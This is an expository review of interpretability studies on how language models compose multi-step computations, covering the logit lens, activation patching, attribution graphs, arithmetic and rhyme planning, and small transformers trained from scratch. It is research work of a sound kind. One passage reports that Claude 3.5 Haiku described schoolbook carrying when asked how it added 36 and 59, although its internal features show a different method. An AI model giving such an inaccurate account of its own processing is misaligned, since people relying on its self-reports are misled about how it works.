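| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less, and the gap didn't shrink between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their smaller gaps don't show what a model can do in a single pass. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

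Part of the gap may come from difficulty identifying the task rather than from a failure to combine steps. The model has to infer the task from ten pairs, and a title paired with a year could also suggest the year of publication. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2.", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

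### Decoding the middle answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer using the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. The result ranks the whole vocabulary as if the model had to answer at that layer.

At each layer they recorded the reciprocal of the middle answer's best rank across the question's tokens. This score is 1 if the word ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. Because the method decodes single tokens, they used the first token of each word and dropped examples where two of the words begin with the same token, such as "modern" and "moderno".

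Most of the analysis uses Llama 3 3B and examples where it got both the steps and the full question right. Six tasks had fewer than ten such examples and were dropped, leaving twelve.

In the antonym-to-Spanish task, the English antonym peaked clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word became dominant. In the task that goes from a film to its director's birth year, the director's name never appeared. Results could also differ between tasks of the same form, as an intermediate answer appeared in only one of "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double".

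In 82% of individual examples, the middle answer either ranked in the top two at some layer or never reached the top ten. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing. The pattern a task showed was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation).

Averaged over all tasks, the intermediate answer looked clearer when the final answer was correct than when it was wrong. That difference seems to arise because the correct and wrong answers came from different mixes of tasks. Within single tasks, the intermediate answer was often clearly present even when the final answer was wrong, so the model had apparently found it.

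The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer because it detects only what the model stores in the same form as its output words. Calling a computation "direct" therefore means only that no intermediate answer was detectable. An intermediate answer that the lens does detect may not affect the output, which is also a problem with probes.

### Patching the middle answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the middle answer affects the output by patching between tasks that share the first step but differ in the second. Suppose the base prompt requires the Spanish antonym of "bogus" (middle answer "authentic", final answer "auténtico"), and the source prompt requires the German antonym of "philosophical" (middle answer "practical", final answer "praktisch"). They took a single vector from the point in the source run where the middle answer was easiest to decode and inserted it into the base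 run at layer 18. If the vector encodes "practical" and the base run then translates it, the model should answer "práctico", which is wrong for both prompts.

On the antonym tasks, the patch lowered the score of the original answer by 0.95 on average, but raised the score of the predicted answer by only 0.20. It also raised the score of the source prompt's German answer by 0.24. The vector therefore carries some of the intermediate answer, but it also carries either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

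The evidence was weaker in other tasks, with smaller effects in those that go from a product to its company's headquarters or chief executive. When the researchers patched from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double", the patch mainly boosted the source prompt's own answer, as it would if the vector held only that answer. Patches had weaker effects in examples with no decodable middle answer, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of processing. But the causal evidence for a middle answer comes mostly from antonym tasks.

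### When one vector covers both steps

To explain why an intermediate answer appears in some tasks but not others, Khandelwal and Pavlick used vector arithmetic like that in word2vec's *king* and *queen* example. For each task, they fitted a single vector from the input's embedding to the final answer's output vector and measured how well it worked on new examples.

The better this vector fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer ($r^2 = 0.65$, and 0.66 on average over five models). If a model can get from the input to the final answer in one step, it has little need to compute an intermediate answer.

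The relationship is less secure than it appears from $r^2$ alone. It rests on twelve tasks, three of which find an antonym and then translate it, and $r^2$ fell to 0.30 when the researchers decoded the middle answer with a different method. Because the analysis uses first tokens and Llama 3 splits 1971 into "197" and "1", the fit for birth years concerns only the decade, which is much easier to link directly to a title than the exact year.

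Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's basic operations are whatever training has represented well, and that it composes these to handle the rest. If so, "film to director's birth year" could be a basic operation for a model, though a person would call it two steps. They expect compositional processing to generalize better to new cases but didn't test this.

### Subtasks in successive layers

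Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the ABA study, reached a more uniform conclusion in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*. They built 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and capitalizing it ("fast" becomes "Slow"), and tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that models learn the two subtasks from the examples at different depths and then carry them out one after the other.

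One experiment blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward. If the block started early, the model couldn't learn the task. If it started late, the model already had the information it needed and answered normally. If it started in between, the model often gave an intermediate answer, such as "slow" instead of "Slow". Plotted against the starting layer, the share of intermediate answers falls as the share of final answers rises, and the curves cross in an X.

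They also used what they call cross-task patching. They averaged the vector at the last token over 100 two-step prompts and inserted it into prompts that asked for only one of the subtasks and contained no examples. Without examples, a model usually can't tell what a lone "fast" is asking for. The strength of the transfer is the accuracy gained, as a share of what the model gains from five examples of the subtask. These are the results for six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B:

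| First subtask | Second subtask | Strength, first | Strength, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Capitalize | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital of a country | Lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym | Translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Pick the last item | Capital of a country | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Pick the adjective | Antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Pick the last item | First letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The average is 0.66. Antonyms and capitals transferred almost fully whether they came first or second, but changing the case of a word, translating it or selecting it from a list transferred less than half as well as examples did. So the two subtasks aren't equally separable. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers used the best layer for each subtask.

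A transferred vector in this test works like a function vector and does not have to contain a middle answer. Evidence for the middle answer comes from the logit lens, which showed the middle answer peaking in the middle layers and the final answer overtaking it later. But in several of the tasks, the two answers are the same word in different spellings, such as "Paris" and "paris". In those tasks, the late change could mean only that the model determines the spelling last.

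Both studies asked models for an antonym in Spanish or French, and both found signs of an intermediate answer on those tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick found direct processing most clearly in chains of facts about the world, such as going from a film to its director to the director's birth year. Yang, Li and colleagues instead built their tasks mostly from operations that apply to any word, and they acknowledge that pairing such distinct subtasks probably made the X shape easier to see.

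### Attribution graphs

With the logit lens, a researcher has to guess the middle answer in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a guess. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

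Single neurons in an MLP layer are poor units of explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. This is likely because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs using its own units, called features. Training penalizes having many features active at once. Of up to 30 million features, roughly a hundred are active at any one token, and many respond to something recognizable, such as Texas or the names of sports.

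Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, and $D^{k \to \ell}$ is a learned matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer $\ell$.

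Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had removed prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To study a particular prompt, they repair the copy. At each layer and token, they add the exact difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, and they fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes force the copy to reproduce the original output exactly on that prompt. The added differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation and no incoming connections. These nodes show how much of the computation the features leave unexplained.

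With attention fixed, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes $s$:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. As an invented example, suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from three nodes. A "Texas" feature with activation 5 and connection strength 0.4 contributes 2.0, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and connection strength 0.5 contributes 1.5, and an error node contributes 0.3, so the total input is 3.8. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the output.

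A full graph can have millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph records which information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues described, the model matches pointer and address in the attention weights, so an attribution graph would miss that step. The repaired copy could also reach the right output by a route that the original model doesn't use. The researchers therefore test each graph on the original model by suppressing or boosting groups of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

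Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers stress that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The case studies can show that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common it is. Outside researchers can't inspect that model, but Anthropic has released software for making such graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications by researchers from several companies.

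### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital features then both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features, so a single prompt can involve both a compositional and a direct route.

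The interventions mostly fit the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate answer by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features they had found on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". This patches $f(x)$ alone. Some replacements needed a much stronger intervention to work, particularly when the new place wasn't a US state.

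"Sacramento" is also the correct answer to the Oakland prompt, so a patch that copied the final answer instead of the intermediate step would give the same result. This explanation is less likely because the researchers chose and labelled the features before measuring the effect. A stricter test would take the California features from a prompt that asks a different question, such as one about the state's largest city, much as Khandelwal and Pavlick paired Spanish with German.

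Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation (opposite), the word it applies to (small) and the language of the answer, and could swap each group independently. Inserting "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language the prompt used, although the features needed six times their normal activation. Inserting features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot". This is good evidence that the model combines separate parts, at least on this prompt, because the same features worked in all three languages.

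Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku also change how to interpret the antonym-to-Spanish task. That model represents the opposite in features that many languages share and tracks the required language in parallel, rather than finding an English word and then translating it. English seems to be the default output for these shared features. If Llama 3 works the same way, "authentic" would appear in its middle layers before almost any Spanish word with that meaning, whether or not the model ever translates.

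### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for intermediate steps because people learn explicit procedures for it. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and add 3, 5 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gets 95 by combining two results. One group of features estimates the sum at around 92. Another group uses only the last digits and determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

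This works as long as the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 88 would give 85, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

The features that combine last digits act like entries in a memorized addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for them. A feature becomes active when its input exceeds a threshold, and its input is a sum of one term for each number. If $h(a,b)$ is the input for the problem $a + b$, then

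$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then both terms on the left exceed the threshold, and at least one term on the right must as well. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5. No single feature can recognize every pair that sums to 5 straight from the two numbers, so the model needs something in between.

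Suppression experiments confirmed that the two groups of features are largely separate. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" left the estimate of size mostly unaffected, and the model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal started. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, described carrying the one when asked how it had added 36 and 59.

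The model can also use the sum as an intermediate step. In the prompt `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9. Other features respond to the form of the expression, and when they are present, the model uses the 9 in the multiplication that gives 27.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Neurons respond to patterns such as an operand in a certain range, a result that leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number, or two identical operands. No single neuron computes the answer, but their combined contributions usually favour it. The evidence came from symbolic problems like "36+59=", so it was unclear whether the heuristics depend on that format.

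*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on arithmetic presented as symbols, word problems and Python code. Format clearly affected accuracy, with Llama-3-8B getting 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

For each format and each of the four operations, the researchers ranked neurons in the later layers with attribution patching and confirmed the leading candidates with exact patches. For each operation, they then kept the neurons that appeared in the lists for all three formats. When they froze every other MLP neuron in those layers at its average, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve addition and subtraction almost fully, while multiplication and division needed more. Freezing only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while freezing random sets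 of the same size had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and all earlier layers working normally, so they show only that the shared neurons are sufficient for the last part of the computation.

The researchers took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and patched the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Patching about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. It corrected 80% to 85% in multiplication and about 90% in division when the successful run was a word problem. Patching random neurons corrected almost none.

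The experiment doesn't quite support Naganna and colleagues' conclusion that failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of a different circuit. Both runs involve the same numbers, so the successful run already contains the right answer. Many of the shared neurons respond to the result rather than the operands, and the patch covers layers where a probe can already read off the answer. Copying these neurons' activations into the failed run may therefore just insert the answer. If so, the experiment would still show that the three formats share a final stage, but not what went wrong earlier.

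The neurons also didn't always follow the same heuristic in each format. On average, only 30.6% of them had exactly the same labels in all three (53.9% for addition, 20.1% for multiplication), although the labels overlapped far more than expected by chance.

Whether these results are evidence against rule-like computation depends on what counts as a rule. Claude's two routes for addition form a procedure that also applies to journal citations. But it isn't the procedure that works for numbers of any length, which passes a carry from each step to the next. A model that has only the two-route procedure should fail to add in a single pass as numbers get longer, well before they are too long for a schoolchild to add on paper.

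### Planning a rhyme

An intermediate result can also represent a word that the model hasn't written yet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme.

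Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Activating features for "green" at the line break made the model end the line with "green", but activating them at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

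*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained linear probes on open models to predict the final rhyme word of a new line from the vector at the line break before it. It tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, four Gemma-3 models and four Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly beat probes on the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

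They then took a first line ending in "fright", which a couplet might rhyme with "night", and replaced its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear" instead. They counted how often the completed couplet rhymed with "fear". The table gives these percentages for patching every layer at one position, across 100 completions from five pairs of prompts.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
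|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3 27B depends on the line break. Patches at the rhyme word stop working in this model around layer 30, just as patches at the line break begin to work, so the rhyme information apparently moves from one token to the other. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Patching only the path through these heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they patched the entire vector at the best layer. No single head had a measurable effect, so a search that patched one head at a time would have missed them all.

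In Qwen3 32B, a probe can predict the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break, but patching those activations has almost no effect. When the model needs a rhyme, it uses the earlier rhyme word, "fright", directly. The information at the line break is decodable but apparently unused, though it could still make a small contribution that the intact rhyme word overrides.

Ma and Rui's result for Gemma-3 27B is also weaker evidence of planning than the result for Claude. They counted any completion with the right rhyme, so the line break might hold only the sound the second line has to end on, not a particular word.

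## Small models trained from scratch

Researchers can find attention heads that handle roles in Llama-3.1 70B, but they can't tell what in its training produced them, because they can't retrain the model on different text. They also can't be sure that a test combination was absent from its training data. Training a small network from scratch on an artificial task avoids both problems, because the experimenter writes every training example, can withhold particular combinations, and can change the data or the architecture and train again. Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, show when a mechanism forms and what the network did before that.

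### The ABA task without a pretrained model

Li and Webb, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on a short version of the ABA task. (Webb also worked on the Llama study by Yang and colleagues.) Each five-token prompt contains a complete example followed by the first two tokens of a second example. After "p q p r s" the answer is "r" (ABA), and after "p q q r s" it is "s" (ABB). The four different tokens are chosen at random for each prompt. The main network has the GPT-2 small architecture but starts from random weights.

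The trained network developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama. Li and Webb found them by patching between examples that follow different rules but end in the same token, such as "p q p" and "q p p", much as Yang and colleagues did with their role pairs. Patching three heads in layer 1 had the expected effect, and the heads' attention and outputs followed the same patterns as in Llama.

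After this stage, the circuit differs from Llama's, which uses symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. In the small network, the vector at the last token holds "r" and "s" in separate subspaces, one for each role. The middle layers then seem to rotate these subspaces under one rule but not the other, so that the correct token ends up where the output matrix reads it.

A probe supports this account. Li and Webb trained it on prompts with one rule to detect whether the first query token was the answer, then tested it on prompts with the other rule. In layers 0 to 4, the probe had learned to recognize a role rather than the answer, so it was wrong every time under the other rule. From layer 7 on, it was right every time. This is evidence of what can be decoded, but Li and Webb report no intervention on the rotation itself.

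### The flip rate and four kinds of diversity

To compare many networks, Li and Webb needed one number for how far each relies on roles. They averaged the activation at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call these averages $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$. Their difference reflects the rule, because the tokens cancel out. On a new ABA prompt, Li and Webb changed the vector $z$ at the third token to

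$$z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B$$

in every layer at once, and they did the reverse on ABB prompts. If the network uses roles, its answer to "p q p r s" should change from "r" to "s". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
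| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The effect of the number of prompts is the least surprising. With 200 prompts, the networks memorized their training data and failed on new prompts, so they had learned no general solution. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues had already proved that transformers can extend some classification tasks to unseen symbols, but only with very large training sets.

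The effect of tying tokens to roles is more informative, because those networks did handle new prompts of the familiar kind. If "p" only ever plays A, a "p" in third place means the rule is ABA, so the network doesn't need to compare tokens. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles, so tokens that had always played A now played B. Networks trained on fully tied tokens with a vocabulary of 100 failed the reversed test, but networks with larger vocabularies passed it at every level of token-role bias.

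McCoy and colleagues' example of a network trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject raises the same issue of whether a network can use a token in a role it never had in training. This evidence suggests that it can, as long as the vocabulary is large enough.

The ten rules are patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, while the two rules are patterns of three, so the comparison changes the length of the pattern as well as the number of rules. The 98% for untied tokens is also hard to reconcile with the 5% for two rules and 100 tokens, where the tokens are also untied. Li and Webb don't say which vocabulary the 98% refers to.

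### A late switch to roles

Li and Webb measured these flip rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy. After much longer training, the flip rates of networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens rose sharply. These networks first learned a solution that worked on new prompts without using roles, and only later learned one that used them. The delay resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes much later, but here accuracy was already high before the switch.

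A vocabulary of 50 allows only about 11 million prompts, and the training set contained 2 million of them, so a solution based on which tokens occur together could answer many prompts correctly. With this vocabulary, the network with GPT-2's dimensions had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A network with two layers and half a million parameters took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution.

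### The same result without attention

Transformers have features that seem suited to symbols, so Li and Webb removed them one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. One variant gave each position its own MLP weights, and another used a single matrix for queries, keys and the copied content. Both had flip rates of 100%, as did the standard transformer. A third variant, which replaced the usual matching of query and key with a small learned network, had an average flip rate of about 90%.

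A plain MLP with no attention, which receives all the tokens at once as one long vector, reached 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 steps to learn the task, twice as many as the transformer, and failed the reversed test under the same conditions.

Li and Webb conclude that whether symbolic mechanisms emerge depends mainly on the diversity of the data, not the architecture. The evidence for the MLP is weaker than its score suggests, because an MLP has no separate vector for the third token and the intervention therefore shifts the network's entire hidden state. A flip shows that some direction in that state controls the rule, but not that the network attaches a role to a token. The MLP also reads a fixed number of tokens in fixed places, whereas a transformer can apply the same heads anywhere in a text. Li and Webb say it is an open question how the MLP implements the mechanism.

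They found a similar pattern on a binding task. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". The intervention swaps the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair" at the final name, similar to how Feng and Steinhardt exchanged binding IDs. The flip rate was 100% when tokens could serve as either names or attributes, and 44% when each token had a fixed role. It was 23% with a vocabulary of 5 and close to 100% with larger vocabularies.

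### Following a chain of variables

In a program with the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, finding the value of z takes three steps. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 such lines and a final query. The chains of assignments leading to the answer were one to four steps long, and other chains, some branching off the correct one, served as distractors. The trained model answered more than 99.9% of held-out programs correctly.

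It learned in three phases, which recurred in all six training runs:

1. For about 800 steps it got 12% right, having learned only that the answer is a digit.
2. From step 1,200 to step 14,000 it got up to 56% right by giving the number on the first or second line. This often works because long chains tend to start early in a program.
3. After step 34,000 its accuracy jumped from 56% to 99%, whatever the length of the chain.

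To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain, say from 8 to 3, and patched activations from the changed program into the original. A patch succeeded if the network then output 3. In the example, the number moves from "8" to the "b" in `q = b`, then to the "q" in `z = q`, and then to the query. Most of this happens in layers 6 to 9. One head in layer 8 is used in both the second and third steps, so the network reuses a component instead of learning each step separately.

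They also looked for the directions that hold numbers and names. Swapping 10 directions changed the number as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping 26 others changed the variable name in 87%.

A probe on the vector at the end of a program line recovered at most 31% of the assigned values, so it couldn't read a complete table of variables and values there. Wu and colleagues infer that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. However, the query comes last and information flows only forward, so earlier tokens can't depend on which variable the query names, and the network has to work out values on the distractor chains too. The probe's failure fits better with a network that spreads the table over the lines of the program.

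The network passed two tests on new cases. Its accuracy barely changed when 10% of variable-digit pairings were withheld from training. It also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer wasn't near the top of the program. The second result is less impressive if those programs still had 16 lines, since a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines and so at most three competing digits. Patching doesn't explain this result, because the signal already disappears after the second token in four-step chains.

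The finished network still uses the old shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, an early layer copies it straight to the end. This works for programs of the usual length, but accuracy falls sharply for those with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The network uses the general mechanism only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

### Why shortcuts come first

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for the long wait before a general mechanism appears. Training adjusts an attention score in proportion to the weight that the token already receives. If a head puts almost all its weight on a frequent symbol such as "=", the weight on the token that matters is roughly

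$$A \approx e^{-(s_{\text{frequent}} - s_{\text{relevant}})}$$

where the $s$ are the two attention scores. With a gap of 5 between the scores, the weight is below 1%, and so the signal that could correct it is tiny. In a small transformer trained on artificial code, attention did start out on such symbols. Accuracy rose quickly once the variables received more attention than they did. The theory assumes that frequent local patterns dominate the training signal, which Zhao and Du checked in their own setting.

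Networks may not learn the parts of a task in the order a person would. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers trained on arithmetic often learn higher-place digits before lower ones, or learn several skills in parallel. Skills learned in parallel can then interfere with each other and cause errors when the test data change.

### Looking up a number and adding it

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) combines two tasks that a network could learn separately. Each prompt assigns numbers to some of 12 variables and ends with a sum to complete, as in c = 1, b = 17, b + 19 = 36. Either number in the sum can be a variable, and sums wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single MLP.

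The prompts contain no equals sign in the assignments, only a variable followed by its number. The network answers at the "=" that ends the prompt:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number picks up the name of the variable before it, and the "=" picks up the two items in the sum.
2. In layer 2, the "=" matches any variable names against the names stored at the numbers, and copies the numbers that belong to them.
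3. The MLP adds the two numbers.

Steps 1 and 2 are a variation on the induction head. In step 3, the MLP adds without carrying, using waves that repeat every 59 numbers, a known solution to this kind of addition.

Exoo and colleagues tested the MLP that does the addition on its own, instead of using patching. For each possible pair of numbers, they gave it the sum of the two vectors that layer 2 would copy, and it produced the right answer for 99.94% of pairs. In the full network, the vector that enters the MLP is also nearly the same whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or through variables. The MLP is therefore a reusable part, because its addition doesn't depend on where its inputs came from.

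The MLP receives a plain sum of two vectors. This is enough for addition, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, but it would fail for subtraction.

To test the network on new combinations, Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of all pairs of numbers from training in every form, so that if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. They also never let certain variables appear first in a sum, or others last, in training. The network got 99.4% of the withheld sums right and 99.6% of the sums with a variable in a new place. The second result matches the strongest grade on Hadley's scale. To generalize, the network needed at least a quarter of all pairs, and sums of two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as sums without variables.

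Systematic behaviour also came late. The network learned to add within the first 5,000 steps, and shortly afterwards learned to look up variables in about 100 steps. But until about step 14,500 it failed on sums where the variable b was in a position it had never occupied in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have called such a network punctate. In a second run the network failed on k instead, so the gap seems to depend on chance.

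### Applying a function defined in the prompt

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a task in which the prompt defines a new function by example. For example, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The function S outputs its second item, then its first, then its second again, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue". Their transformer has two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer, and it got 94% of test problems right.

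The network translates the example into positions, so "pink blue pink" becomes "third symbol, first symbol, third symbol". It then labels the colours in the new problem by position, red as first and blue as third, and writes them out in the order third, first, third. Tang and colleagues found no function vector, and probes could not identify from the activations which function a prompt used, so the function S seems to exist in the network only as an order of positions.

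Swapping the position information of A and B early in the circuit made the head that produces the output shift its attention from the correct colour to the other one, as predicted. A random shuffle of positions had no such effect. Overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads perform the same function. The main steps reappeared in a second network with three layers in each half, which learned functions with up to five arguments.

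Each test combination was new as a whole, but its individual definitions could have occurred in training, so this is a weaker test than the one for addition. The circuit is also brittle, since accuracy dropped to chance when Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B". In training, the function symbol always came second, so nothing required the network to recognize it elsewhere.

### Networks that don't generalize

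Small transformers don't always find a general solution. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026), networks had to answer questions about the shape of the object on the right, a type of question missing from training. Accuracy stayed between 18% and 24% across a tenfold range of learning rates, no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers. The training data may have made memorization too easy, and the paper's proposed test is to withhold more types of question.

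*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers to predict the outcome of actions, some of which undo each other. The networks generalized poorly when trained on single actions, but predicted at least 93% of unseen outcomes correctly when trained on pairs of actions with the state in between hidden. Even then, they never learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

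A model also can't memorize answers if the tokens change meaning from one prompt to the next. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used this setup for arithmetic on abstract elements, and its transformers generalized even to algebraic systems absent from training. One of the mechanisms it found copies the answer for $a \cdot b$ when the question is $b \cdot a$.

### What carries over to large models

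The vocabularies in these studies are a tiny fraction of the size of GPT-2 small's. Tang and colleagues used 9 symbols and 6 colours, and Exoo and colleagues used 59 numbers and 12 variables. Each network also uses all its capacity for a single task, while a language model's attention heads serve many tasks.

The exact circuits in small models often don't appear in large ones. Li and Webb's network reproduced only the first stage of the mechanism found in Llama. They suspect that the later stages need more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this. According to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), large models from different families also differ in the attention patterns they use for variable binding and for finding the indirect object. Simpler components seem more likely to recur across models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026)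 notes that "successor heads", which move one step along a sequence such as the numbers, appear in GPT-2 small, Pythia and several other models.

The findings about data are more likely to hold, at least in direction. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images shifted a transformer's binding from matching position to matching content. Ordinary text has far more than 500 different words, which should favour roles, according to Li and Webb's results. But it also ties words to roles. For example, "bread" is rarely the subject of "eats". Their reversed test suggests that a large vocabulary can make up for this, but it used random tokens and one or two kinds of task.

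Zhao and Du more directly traced the formation of dependency circuits by using saved checkpoints of Pythia, a real language model. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with an added objective based on their theory, and this improved performance on variable binding more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Checkpoints can show when a circuit appears in a large model, but finding out which part of the data produced it would still require training the model again without that part.

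## What patching and circuit analysis cannot establish

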